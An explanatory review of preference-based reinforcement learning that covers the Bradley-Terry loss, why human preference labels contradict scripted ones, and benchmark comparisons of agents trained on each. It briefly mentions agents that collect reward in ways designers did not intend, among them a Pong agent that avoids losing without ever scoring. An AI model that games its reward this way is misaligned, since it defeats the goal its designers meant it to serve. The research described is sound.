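# Crowdsourced human feedback in reinforcement learning: why labels vary, and how filtering reduces the noise

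## How does an agent learn from preference labels, and who supplies them?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy, and training adjusts this policy to maximize the total reward over time. In most benchmark environments, a programmer writes the reward by hand, and it is called the task reward. For example, a simulated walking robot earns more the farther it moves.

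Rewards are hard to write for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and agents often find ways to collect reward that the designer never intended. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead. An annotator watches two short clips of behaviour, called segments, and gives a preference label, which records which clip is better or that they are equally good. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this method up to deep neural networks in Atari games and simulated robotics. Their contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared clips of one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per answer on average. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

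### From two clips to a trained agent

Much of the later work uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot try anything out during training. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, built a widely used collection of such recordings, typically about a million steps per task. With preference labels, the chain from clips to agent has five steps:

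1. A program draws pairs of segments from the stored data. For their locomotion tasks Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, drew 2,000 pairs per dataset, each segment 200 steps long, or four seconds of video.
2. An annotator labels each pair. The label is (1, 0) if the first segment is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict from these labels how good each single step of behaviour is.
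4. The reward model scores every step in the stored data, and its scores stand in for the task reward.
5. An ordinary offline algorithm trains the policy on the scored data.

The agent's training depends heavily on a small number of labels. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) collected only 100 labels for each of their medium-sized maze tasks, where the stored data contain about a million steps. The agent never sees the task reward, so nothing after step 3 corrects a mistake in the reward model.

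Christiano and colleagues instead trained the agent online, with annotators labelling clips of its new behaviour throughout. When the researchers collected labels only at the start of training, the results were poor because those labels covered too little of what the agent later did. Some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Offline training probably suffers less from this problem, since the labelled clips come from the same recordings that the policy learns from, and many offline algorithms keep the policy close to the behaviour in those recordings.

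### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The reward model scores single steps, but annotators judge whole segments. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison, connects the two. Write R₀ and R₁ for the sums of the predicted rewards over the two segments. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers segment 1 is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp(R_1)}{\exp(R_0) + \exp(R_1)}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat{r}(s^i_t, a^i_t)$$

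where r̂ is the reward model's score for taking action a in state s. Only the difference between the sums matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the odds that one beats the other. It also means that labels leave the reward's zero point open: if the model added the same amount to every step, none of its predictions for segments of equal length would change.

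Training searches for the reward model that makes the collected labels as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labels (y₀, y₁):

$$L = -\left[\, y_0 \log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) + y_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) \,\right]$$

Suppose the reward model's predicted rewards sum to 3.0 for one clip and 2.0 for the other. The formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the annotator prefers the first. If the annotator labels the first as better, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator presses the wrong button and flips the label, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. If the annotator marks a tie, the loss is 0.81.

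The loss is exactly 1.0 higher for the flipped label than for the correct one, because the difference always equals the gap between the two sums. With sums of 8.0 and 2.0, the loss would be almost zero for a correct label and about 6.0 for a flipped one. Training therefore reacts most strongly to labels that contradict a clear prediction. This helps correct wrong predictions, but it is harmful when the label itself is wrong.

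Christiano and colleagues reduced the effect by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that human raters still make errors even when the difference between two clips is extreme. Under that assumption, the predicted probability becomes 0.9P + 0.05, which is never below 0.05, so a single label can add no more than about 3.0 to the loss. The loss that Yuan and colleagues give for their reward models does not include this adjustment.

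### Task reward, scripted labels and human labels

Experiments on human feedback usually compare three agents that use the same algorithm but get their reward from different sources. The oracle agent trains directly on the task reward. The scripted agent learns from labels made by a program, which adds up the task reward over each segment and marks the segment with the higher sum as better. The human-labelled agent learns from labels made by people. Any gap in performance between the oracle and scripted agents is the effect of learning from comparisons instead of the task reward. Any further gap between the scripted and human-labelled agents is the effect of having people, rather than a program, supply the labels.

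Papers differ in what they mean by "oracle". *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, uses it for an error-free script, not an agent that trains on the task reward. *RIME* (2024) uses the word the same way. Some scripts also return a tie when the two sums are close. In *RIME*, the threshold is a tenth of the current agent's average total reward over a stretch of the same length.

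Human labels come from people with different levels of expertise. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm, though one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks to save time. Kim and colleagues did all their own labelling, arguing that control tasks need feedback from domain experts and that labels from crowdsourcing platforms can be noisy. Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 people, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics research. Labels like these, collected from many paid and usually non-expert people, are called crowdsourced labels.

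Most researchers use scripts to supply the labels because experiments have to be repeated many times. Human labels for a single experiment are affordable. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. But Lee and colleagues ran every combination of task, algorithm and script ten times, and in online training every run produces new clips that need new labels. A script supplies them immediately, for free and without limit. An error-free script also gives the same pair the same label every time, and researchers can program a script to make errors of a known kind and size.

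Because human labels cost more than scripted ones, the 2017 experiments used fewer runs with them. Each scripted result averages five runs on the robot tasks and three on the Atari games, but each human result comes from one run, so some of the gaps between them could be luck. Offline datasets ease this problem because researchers can collect human labels once and reuse them in as many runs as they like. Even so, Yuan and colleagues observe that the earlier benchmarks for comparative feedback all used scripted labels, and so tested algorithms as if an expert who never makes mistakes could supply unlimited labels.

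### The normalized score

Raw reward totals differ wildly between environments, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent's return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A return is the total reward over an episode, averaged over many episodes. Returns are rescaled so that an agent that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100, though scores can fall outside this range. The measure is still in use. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 (random) and 12,135 (expert) for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, so an agent with a return of about 5,927 would score 50.

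What counts as an expert depends on the task. For the locomotion robots, Fu and colleagues used an agent they had trained with a strong standard algorithm. For the simulated hand, they used a policy that first imitated human demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning. For AntMaze, where a four-legged robot looks for a maze's exit, they used an estimate of the highest possible score. An AntMaze run earns 1 if the robot reaches the exit and 0 otherwise, so the normalized score is in effect the percentage of successful runs. A ten-point gain on AntMaze is quite a different amount of improvement from a ten-point gain on HalfCheetah, and this difference is not visible in averages across tasks.

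Lee and colleagues use a similar name, "normalized returns", for a different measure. They divide the agent's return by that of an oracle agent, which is trained on the task reward. A value of 1 means the two returns are equal, but doesn't show how either agent compares with an expert.

Both measures count task reward, whether the agent learned from scripted or human labels. Yuan and colleagues list this among the open problems in their work, since real applications may have no predefined reward to measure against. It also favors the scripted labels, because they are derived from the task reward. An agent that faithfully follows its human annotators will score lower wherever they wanted something other than that reward.

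### Four things that go by the name of noise

Researchers often call human labels noisy, and they can mean any of four things.

Sometimes the annotator applies a different criterion from the script. Kim and colleagues show an AntMaze pair in which the human label reflected the robot's direction of travel and the scripted label did not, so the two conflict even though the human made no mistake. The contradiction rate, the share of human labels that differ from the scripted label for the same pair, includes both such cases and real errors. Label error is a narrower term for a label that goes against the criterion the annotator was asked to apply.

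A random slip, where the annotator knows which clip is better but presses the wrong button, is an error in that sense. Lee and colleagues simulate such slips with a script that flips each label with a probability of 10%. The 2017 loss implies half as many wrong labels, because it assumes that 10% of answers are random, and random answers are right half the time. Another of their scripts draws its labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which concentrates the errors on pairs with similar reward sums. A pair with task-reward sums of 3.0 and 2.0 gets the wrong label 27% of the time, while a pair with sums of 8.0 and 2.0 almost never does.

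Annotators can also share a bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that an annotator may remember the end of a clip better than its beginning, and they model this by multiplying a step's weight by 0.9 for each step between it and the end. A fall ten steps before the end then counts about a third as much as a fall in the last frame. If all annotators share this bias, they will agree with one another and still be wrong, so hiring more of them does not help. More annotators do help with random mistakes, because the majority can outvote whoever makes them.

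Finally, people disagree with each other. Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run as one possible reason why human labels did somewhat worse than scripted ones on most of their Atari games, along with labelling errors and the uneven pace of labelling. They did not measure how much each contributed. Two labels for the same pair are enough to detect a disagreement, but its cause is hard to determine. One of the labellers may have made a mistake, or both may have consistently applied different criteria.

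These distinctions matter for a claim in the introduction to *Uni-RLHF*. Yuan and colleagues write that when labels come from people instead of scripts, factors such as the experimental setup and the number of annotators "can introduce significant variability in final performance." They give this as a reason to standardize how labels are collected, but they don't quantify the variability. The following sections cover the experiments available to test this claim.

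## Why do human labels differ from scripted labels?

A script labels a pair of clips by comparing only their total task reward, which weights every time step equally. Anything that the task reward omits or that happens after a clip ends has no effect on the label. People comparing the same clips remember a fall better than uneventful frames, and they consider where the robot is heading and what will probably happen next. These habits would make some human labels contradict the scripted ones even if no annotator ever pressed the wrong button.

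### Striking moments and the order of events

Kim and colleagues designed their reward model on the assumption that some moments count for more than others. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on people's sensitivity to remarkable moments. They also cite an eye-tracking study of video game players, who took longer to react and moved their eyes more often in situations that could bring a large reward or penalty. In the Bradley-Terry formula, Kim and colleagues therefore replace the plain sums of predicted rewards with weighted ones:

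$$R_i = \sum_t w_t \, \hat{r}_t$$

The predicted reward r̂ₜ now depends on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip. If every weight is 1 and the reward depends only on the current state and action, the formula reduces to the standard one.

Suppose one robot earns 1 per step for 99 steps and then −10 for falling at the last step, while another earns 0.8 per step for 100 steps and stays up. Their totals are 89 and 80, so a script that compares the totals ranks the robot that fell higher. If the fall counts five times as much as any other step, the first total drops to 49 and the ranking reverses.

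Kim and colleagues trained their network on human labels and examined the weights it learned for the AntMaze robot. The weights jumped when the robot turned toward the goal and when it flipped over. This is indirect evidence about the annotators, because the moments that helped the network predict their labels may not be the reasons for their choices.

Human labels can also depend on the order of events. Kim and colleagues used 300 human labels to teach Hopper, a one-legged robot, to turn two backflips in a single jump. An annotator can count the rotations in a video, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't easily separate the first from the second, because the robot passes through much the same poses in both. An agent trained with that kind of reward model failed to learn the double backflip, and a script that adds up such rewards has the same limitation.

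### Direction, posture and unfinished work

In AntMaze, annotators were told to prefer the robot that reaches the goal soonest without wandering or falling. They were to mark down a robot that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot. Direction predicts where the robot will be a few seconds later, which is why it decided the human label in Kim and colleagues' example pair.

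The paper gives a second AntMaze pair in which one robot is closer to the goal but lying on its back. The script ranks that robot higher, but the annotator prefers the other. However, the paper also describes the AntMaze task reward as zero everywhere except near the goal, so two robots that both stop short would have equal reward sums. The script in this example apparently used some measure of distance. The formula given for the script also has no option for a tie, so pairs with equal sums get an arbitrary winner. This alone could cause some disagreements on tasks with rare rewards.

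Annotators can also give credit for work in progress. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, labelled clips of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. The arm has to complete four jobs in order, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle. The reward is sparse, and two other possible jobs, such as turning on a burner, earn nothing. The labelling guidelines had three levels:

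1. Prefer the arm that completed more of the four rewarded jobs.
2. If the number is equal, prefer the arm that completed fewer of the unrewarded ones.
3. If that is equal too, prefer the arm that was working on another rewarded job.

Only the first level matches the task reward. If one arm has carried the kettle halfway to its place and the other has done nothing, the task rewards sum to zero for both, but an annotator who follows the guidelines will still prefer the first arm. For HalfCheetah, the running robot, An and colleagues told annotators to look at distance first and to choose the more stable posture when distances were similar.

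Kim and colleagues compared their own labels with the script's and found disagreement rates that were "quite high across all tasks". They conclude that results from scripted labels can be misleading. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers did the labelling themselves. They watched three-second clips and could mark a tie when they couldn't decide. However, they also wrote the instructions, which require annotators to overrule distance in several named situations. Part of the disagreement was therefore intended, and the comparison doesn't separate it from mistakes.

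### A faster walker and a steadier one

The instructions for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, show how such a conflict arises. The robot should move as far to the right as possible while using little energy. If it is about to fall or walks abnormally, for instance by slipping or using only one leg, the annotator should rank it lower even if it went farther. If the two robots are almost tied, the annotator should prefer the one that went farther. The task reward has three parts: forward speed, a bonus for each step the robot stays up, and a penalty for effort.

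In this example, two clips last 100 steps each, with equal effort and a bonus of 1 per step. The numbers are invented but follow the structure of the reward. Robot A moves at speed 3 throughout, but it pitches forward near the end, and by the last frame its fall is unavoidable. Robot B walks steadily at speed 2.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed | 300 | 200 |
| Bonus for staying up | 100 | 100 |
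| Sum | 400 | 300 |
| Choice of the script | better | worse |
| Choice of the instructed annotator | worse | better |

Robot A receives the full bonus because it hasn't yet hit the ground. The script and the annotator each apply their own rule correctly but choose different labels, so the pair counts towards the contradiction rate even though neither label is an error.

Whether the two labels agree also depends on where the clips are cut. If both clips ran for another 50 steps, robot A would fall, the episode would end, and its sum would stay at about 400. Robot B would reach 450, and the scripted label would match the annotator's. Longer clips would not remove every conflict. A robot that hops quickly on one leg may never fall, so its sum stays higher however long the clip runs. Annotators following the instruction would still rank it lower, because the instruction includes a standard for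 how a robot should walk that the reward lacks.

Human labels can contradict scripted labels for two reasons. The annotator may judge behavior by the same task reward as the script but look further ahead, or may judge it by something other than that reward. Counting the task reward over a long enough period would resolve the first kind of disagreement but not the second.

### The regret account of preference

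Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, turned the idea of looking ahead into a formula. They call the sum of rewards over a clip its partial return. In the standard model, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\right)$$

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the Bradley-Terry formula in another form. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best that was possible. They call this shortfall regret. If actions always have the same result, the regret of a clip is

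$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

V*(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy would still collect from state s. The formula takes what was achievable at the start of the clip and subtracts what the agent collected plus what is still achievable at the end. A clip of perfect play has a regret of 0, and every mistake adds to it. The probability of preferring clip 1 becomes

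$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\right)$$

In a small maze, each move subtracts 1 point, and the episode ends at the goal. Two agents start five moves from the goal and make two moves each. The first walks toward the goal and ends three moves away, while the second walks in the opposite direction and ends seven moves away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The first agent's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model gives the first agent a 0.98 probability of being preferred.

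The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a car is speeding toward a brick wall when the clip ends, while a second car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The second car loses points for the scrape, so it has the lower partial return, and a script would label the car that is about to crash as better. The same reversal occurs in the walker example. If 600 steps remain at the start and an optimal walker earns 4 per step, the achievable total is 2,400. Robot A collects 400 and can earn nothing more, so its regret is 2,000. Robot B collects 300 and could still earn 2,000 in the remaining 500 steps, so its regret is 100.

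Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants watched a delivery van move around a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost points for each move, with the amount depending on the road surface. The researchers explained the rewards to participants as sums of money and had them drive the van before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They removed participants who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

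The participants' labels depended on more than partial return, the reward collected in the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The regret model also predicted held-out labels better than partial return did, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69.

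These losses mean that the regret model typically gave the participant's answer a probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for partial return and 0.50 for guessing. Regret predicts the answers better, but only modestly, and both models leave most of the variation unexplained. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under either formula. The choice of pairs didn't favour regret, since Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of labels solely to help the partial return model learn better rewards.

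This experiment is useful because the researchers taught participants the same reward that a script would add up, and their answers still departed from the sum in a predictable direction. In the walker and kitchen tasks, some disagreement was certain because the instructions added criteria that the reward didn't contain.

#### When a contradicting label contains more information

Labels based on regret can contain information about the reward that labels from an error-free script lack. Knox and colleagues prove this with a choice between two actions. The safe action always earns 0, while the risky action has equal chances of earning a prize or −10. On average, the risky action is better than the safe one if the prize is 11 but worse if it is 9.

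An error-free script ranks the clips in the same order in both cases: first the clip in which the gamble pays off, then the safe clip, then the clip in which the gamble fails. No number of such labels can show which action an agent should take. Regret in tasks with chance outcomes depends on the quality of the decision, so the formula compares the value of each action with the value of the best one:

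$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Q*(s, a) is the average total reward after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. With a prize of 11, both risky clips have lower regret than the safe one, even the clip in which the gamble failed. With a prize of 9, the safe clip has the lowest regret. Labels based on regret therefore identify the better action, though one of them contradicts the script.

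Knox and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited labels based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the original, and that labels based on partial return sometimes aren't. For example, adding 2 to every step of the small maze would change the reward per step from −1 to +1. The label probabilities under partial return would stay the same, but the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever.

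The proof assumes that people judge by regret, but there are reasons to doubt this. To rank clips this way, an annotator must recognise good play, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. People may also prefer a lucky outcome to a sound decision. Knox and colleagues' delivery task didn't test this because it had no chance outcomes, but they suspect that people can judge in either way, depending on how researchers train them and ask the question. Most reward models also assume partial return. If annotators judge by regret, researchers who use such a model will misinterpret some of their labels, however carefully the annotators work. This may matter little in practice when labels are plentiful, since both models led to nearly optimal driving with the larger sets of human labels.

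### Differences too small to see

Scripts also distinguish between clips that look the same to a person. A script without a tie threshold will always label a clip with a reward sum of 300.4 as better than one with 300.0. An and colleagues note that a person probably couldn't tell two largely overlapping clips apart. The effort penalty in the locomotion tasks can also separate clips that look alike, because the program calculates it from motor commands that don't appear in the video.

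An annotator who marks a pair as a tie because they can't see a difference is following the instructions correctly. Researchers choose whether to count that tie as contradicting the scripted label. A script can imitate this limit of human perception with a tie threshold, but the threshold has to suit the task. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used one in most of its simulated tasks but dropped it for a maze task, where it would have turned the overwhelming majority of labels into ties.

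### The 60% contradiction rate on the pen tasks

Yang and colleagues also report two of the few published contradiction rates for human labels. The task is Adroit pen, in which a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom manipulates a pen. The pen-human dataset contains recordings of people controlling the hand, and pen-cloned mixes such recordings with those of a policy trained to imitate them. The human labels contradicted the task reward in 60% of pairs on pen-human and 55% on pen-cloned. Yang and colleagues call the annotations "exceptionally noisy" and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their agent's performance in these tasks.

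#### Whose labels they were

Yang and colleagues used the pen labels that Kim and colleagues had released, without changing them, and An and colleagues used the same source. Each dataset has 100 labelled pairs. The Preference Transformer paper describes labels that its authors made for AntMaze, locomotion and robot-arm tasks, but doesn't mention the pen tasks. The same researchers probably labelled those too. If so, the highest contradiction rates in this literature come from experts, not a crowd.

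The paper also omits the instruction for the pen tasks, so a researcher can count contradictions but can't count label errors.

#### What the percentages can and cannot mean

Random errors alone would not normally push the contradiction rate above 50%. An annotator who guesses at random agrees with the script about half the time, and one who pays some attention to the reward does better. But the samples are small. Over 100 pairs, an annotator guessing at random has about a 3% chance of contradicting the script on at least 60 and about an 18% chance of contradicting it on at least 55. The pen-cloned result is well within the range of chance, and the pen-human result is near the edge of that range.

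How ties are counted could make a larger difference. Yang and colleagues define the rate as the fraction of preferences that contradict the task reward, but they give no rule for ties in their analysis of label noise. If they counted each human tie as a contradiction whenever the scripted label had a winner, the rate among human labels that weren't ties would be lower than the headline figure. The table shows how much lower, assuming that every scripted label had a winner.

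| Share of human labels that are ties | Contradictions among the other labels, pen-human | Contradictions among the other labels, pen-cloned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 55% |
| 10% | 56% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 44% |
| 30% | 43% | 36% |
| 40% | 33% | 25% |

If the annotators had marked 40% of the pen-human pairs as ties, they would have agreed with the script on two thirds of the rest. Ties in the scripted labels could also raise the count of contradictions. An and colleagues describe the Adroit reward as sparse, so many clips may have equal reward sums. The script would then label pairs of these clips as ties, and every human choice between them might count as a contradiction.

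Mixing up the label codes would also produce rates above 50%. Kim and colleagues use 0 when the first clip is better and 0.5 for a tie, while Yang and colleagues use 1 when the first clip is better and 0 for a tie. There is no sign that anyone converted the labels incorrectly, but a rate above 50% is a reason to check.

#### Noise or different criteria?

To support their reading, Yang and colleagues added artificial errors to scripted labels for a four-legged robot. Every method they tested performed worse as the share of corrupted labels approached 50%. Random errors at that rate are therefore harmful, but the experiment doesn't test whether the errors in the pen labels are random, and the results on the pen tasks suggest they are not.

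Agents trained on the pen labels earned more task reward than agents trained on the task reward itself, even though the labels contradict that reward more often than not. This suggests that the labels are not mostly noise. An and colleagues trained agents on the labels with DPPO, a method that moves the policy toward preferred clips and away from rejected ones without using a reward model. These agents reached normalized scores of 76.3 on pen-human and 75.1 on pen-cloned. Yang and colleagues' agents scored 70.2 and 89.0 with the same labels. Agents that learned from the task reward scored between 42 and 54, depending on the dataset and the algorithm.

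The labels may differ because the annotators applied a sensible criterion other than the total reward over a clip. A clip that starts with the pen almost in position can earn a high total with little effort. A clip in which the hand recovers from a poor grip may earn less but show better control. An annotator who prefers the second clip disagrees with the script, yet an agent that learns from this label may well earn more reward in the long run. The regret model predicts this pattern, although nobody has tested it on these labels.

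But the recordings could also explain the high scores, regardless of the labels. Both pen datasets contain human demonstrations, and a policy that only copies them may already do fairly well. DPPO keeps the policy close to the preferred clips, and Yang and colleagues added a component that imitates the recorded behaviour after the plain version of their method failed on the pen task. They had moved most of their experiments away from this family of datasets to avoid a known problem called survival instinct, in which offline agents score well even when their rewards are wrong.

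Results from other methods also fit this explanation. With the same labels, agents that used Kim and colleagues' reward model scored 53.0 and 42.9 with one offline algorithm and 31.6 and 18.3 with another. A method called LiRE scored only 4.5 and 14.4, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its need for clips that appear in several pairs. On pen-human, scores from the same labels range from 4.5 to 76.3 depending on the method, so they are a poor measure of label quality. The comparison with task reward is weak for a similar reason. An and colleagues suspect that the algorithms behind the task-reward scores perform poorly with the hand's many joints, so beating those scores doesn't prove that the labels were better than the reward.

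The pen results therefore don't support the claim that 60% of the labels are wrong, but they don't establish that the annotators had a better criterion either. Two experiments could separate the explanations. The first is to train the same agents on the same pairs with randomly shuffled labels. If the scores stay high, they come from the recordings. The second is to have another person label the pairs under the same written instruction. If the labels are noise, the two annotators should disagree about as often as chance predicts. If they share a criterion that differs from the task reward, they should mostly agree with each other and differ from the scripted labels on the same pairs.

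## Do agents trained on human labels do worse than agents trained on scripted labels?

At least five papers from 2017 to 2026 compare agents trained on human labels with agents trained on scripted labels. This comparison measures how much contradictory labels affect an agent's performance, which a contradiction rate doesn't show. On average, agents trained on human labels score about the same or slightly lower. On single datasets, the gap can exceed 50 points in either direction. Changing only the reward model can also reverse which agent scores higher, even when the labels stay the same.

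### Robots and Atari games in 2017

The earliest of the five comparisons covers eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. For each robot task, Christiano and colleagues trained one agent on 700 human labels and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted labels. Depending on the task, the 700 human labels were as useful as roughly 350 to 700 scripted ones.

The four-legged Ant robot was an exception, with human labels clearly beating scripted ones. Annotators had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The task reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped the agent less than the annotators' judgments did.

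On the Atari games, the agents learned from 5,500 human labels each. In most games they did as well as agents with the same number of scripted labels, or slightly worse. Often they matched agents that had 40% fewer scripted labels, which would be 3,300. Two games stood out:

- In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, while scripted labels eventually brought it close to the level of an agent trained on the task reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge.
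- In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that explores at random rarely manages to pass another car, so the task reward gives it little to learn from. Annotators tended to prefer any progress toward passing. The agent trained on their labels beat the agent that learned from the task reward with the same algorithm.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons why agents trained on human labels usually do slightly worse: labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of labelling. Only the third is unrelated to the annotators' judgment. Their method asks for many labels early in training and fewer later, so that the reward model keeps up with the agent's changing behaviour. A contractor who works in bursts labels many clips from one stage of training and few from the next. The researchers attribute the irregular progress of their Hopper agent to one contractor who departed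 from the schedule. This problem doesn't arise in offline experiments, where all the clips exist before anyone starts labelling, so a gap in those experiments needs another explanation.

The 2017 comparison was also fairer to the annotators than many later ones. Christiano and colleagues removed the effort penalty, which annotators can't see in a video, from the robot tasks, while the offline locomotion benchmarks still include it. The main weakness of the 2017 results is still that each human score comes from a single run.

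### Simpler reward models lose more on human labels

Kim and colleagues ran each condition eight times. They supplied the human labels themselves, giving 100 for each medium maze, 1,000 for each large maze, and 100 or 500 for each locomotion and robot-arm dataset. All agents used implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that estimates values only for actions that appear in the recordings.

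The experiment compared three reward models. A plain network scored each step on its own, a recurrent network also used earlier steps, and the Preference Transformer also weighted some steps more than others. The table gives normalized scores for the AntMaze and locomotion tasks, and success rates for the robot arm, first with scripted labels and then with human ones.

| Tasks | Agent trained on task reward | Plain network, scripted → human | Recurrent network, scripted → human | Preference Transformer, scripted → human |
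|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.8 | 26.3 → 20.2 | 39.0 → 24.3 | 50.0 → 49.4 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 79.6 → 62.4 | 85.6 → 71.0 | 80.1 → 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 77.3 → 72.8 | 73.4 → 68.7 | 77.6 → 74.7 |

The two simpler reward models lost between 5 and 17 points when human labels replaced scripted ones, while the Preference Transformer's results ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 4. This is expected because the plain network is built on the same rule as the script, and can't represent the order of events or the extra weight annotators give to striking moments. Part of the loss therefore comes from a mismatch between the labels and the reward model, and would remain even if the annotators made no mistakes.

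Most of the plain network's average loss on locomotion comes from one dataset, hopper-medium-replay, which contains everything a partly trained one-legged robot did during training. The score there fell from 62.8 to 11.6. On the other three locomotion datasets, the plain network lost only about 6 points on average. The eight runs with human labels on hopper-medium-replay had a standard deviation of 30 points, so a few good or bad runs changed the mean a lot.

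Overall, the Preference Transformer scored about the same on AntMaze with human labels as with scripted ones, because two large differences cancelled out. Both were in the large maze, with 1,000 labels per dataset. Human labels lowered the score from 44.5 to 19.6 on recordings with varied start and goal positions, but raised it from 23.1 to 42.4 on recordings with hand-picked goals. The same researchers wrote the instructions and labelled the clips for both datasets, so a difference in the labellers' skill can't explain the opposite results.

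### An algorithm that does worse on scripted labels

An and colleagues added a second offline algorithm, conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the recordings. They trained agents on Preference Transformer rewards with both algorithms and compared these agents with ones trained by their own method, DPPO, which uses no reward model. Each result for human labels is an average of five runs, and each dataset had 100 to 500 labels.

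With human labels, the average scores on the locomotion tasks were 78.8 for DPPO, 67.8 for IQL and 62.2 for CQL. When An and colleagues switched to scripted labels, DPPO and IQL performed about as before, but CQL did much worse. They take this as further evidence that researchers shouldn't treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable. They don't explain the drop, but it shows that human labels can produce better results than error-free scripted ones.

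Their results also show how much scores vary when the labels don't change at all. For Hopper and Walker2d, An and colleagues reused the labels that Kim and colleagues had released, together with the same type of reward model and the same offline algorithm. The two groups nevertheless obtained quite different scores from human labels:

| Dataset | Kim and colleagues | An and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
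| hopper-medium-replay | 84.5 ± 4.1 | 59.7 ± 25.8 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 71.3 ± 10.3 | 43.3 ± 39.8 |

When the experiment was repeated, the scores were 25 and 28 points lower, a larger difference than any average gap between human and scripted labels in Kim and colleagues' results. Differences in software or settings may have contributed, and so may chance. A score from scripted labels in one paper is therefore a poor baseline for a score from human labels in another.

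### Crowdsourced labels on robots, games and driving

All the offline labels so far came from researchers or from people who followed their protocol closely. Yuan and colleagues compared labels from their crowd of about 100 paid workers with scripted labels across locomotion, AntMaze, the simulated hand, Atari games and driving, with three runs per result. Besides IQL and CQL, they used TD3BC, an offline algorithm that penalizes the policy for departing from the recorded actions. On the robot tasks, they trained both a plain network and a transformer modelled on the Preference Transformer.

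The table gives average normalized scores for nine locomotion datasets, the average success rate for three driving tasks, and raw scores for five Atari games. The values after ± are standard deviations.

| Test | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowdsourced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, IQL, plain network | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Locomotion, IQL, transformer | 81.6 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Locomotion, CQL, plain network | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
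| Locomotion, CQL, transformer | 78.3 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| Locomotion, TD3BC, plain network | unreliable | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| Locomotion, TD3BC, transformer | unreliable | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Driving, IQL | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
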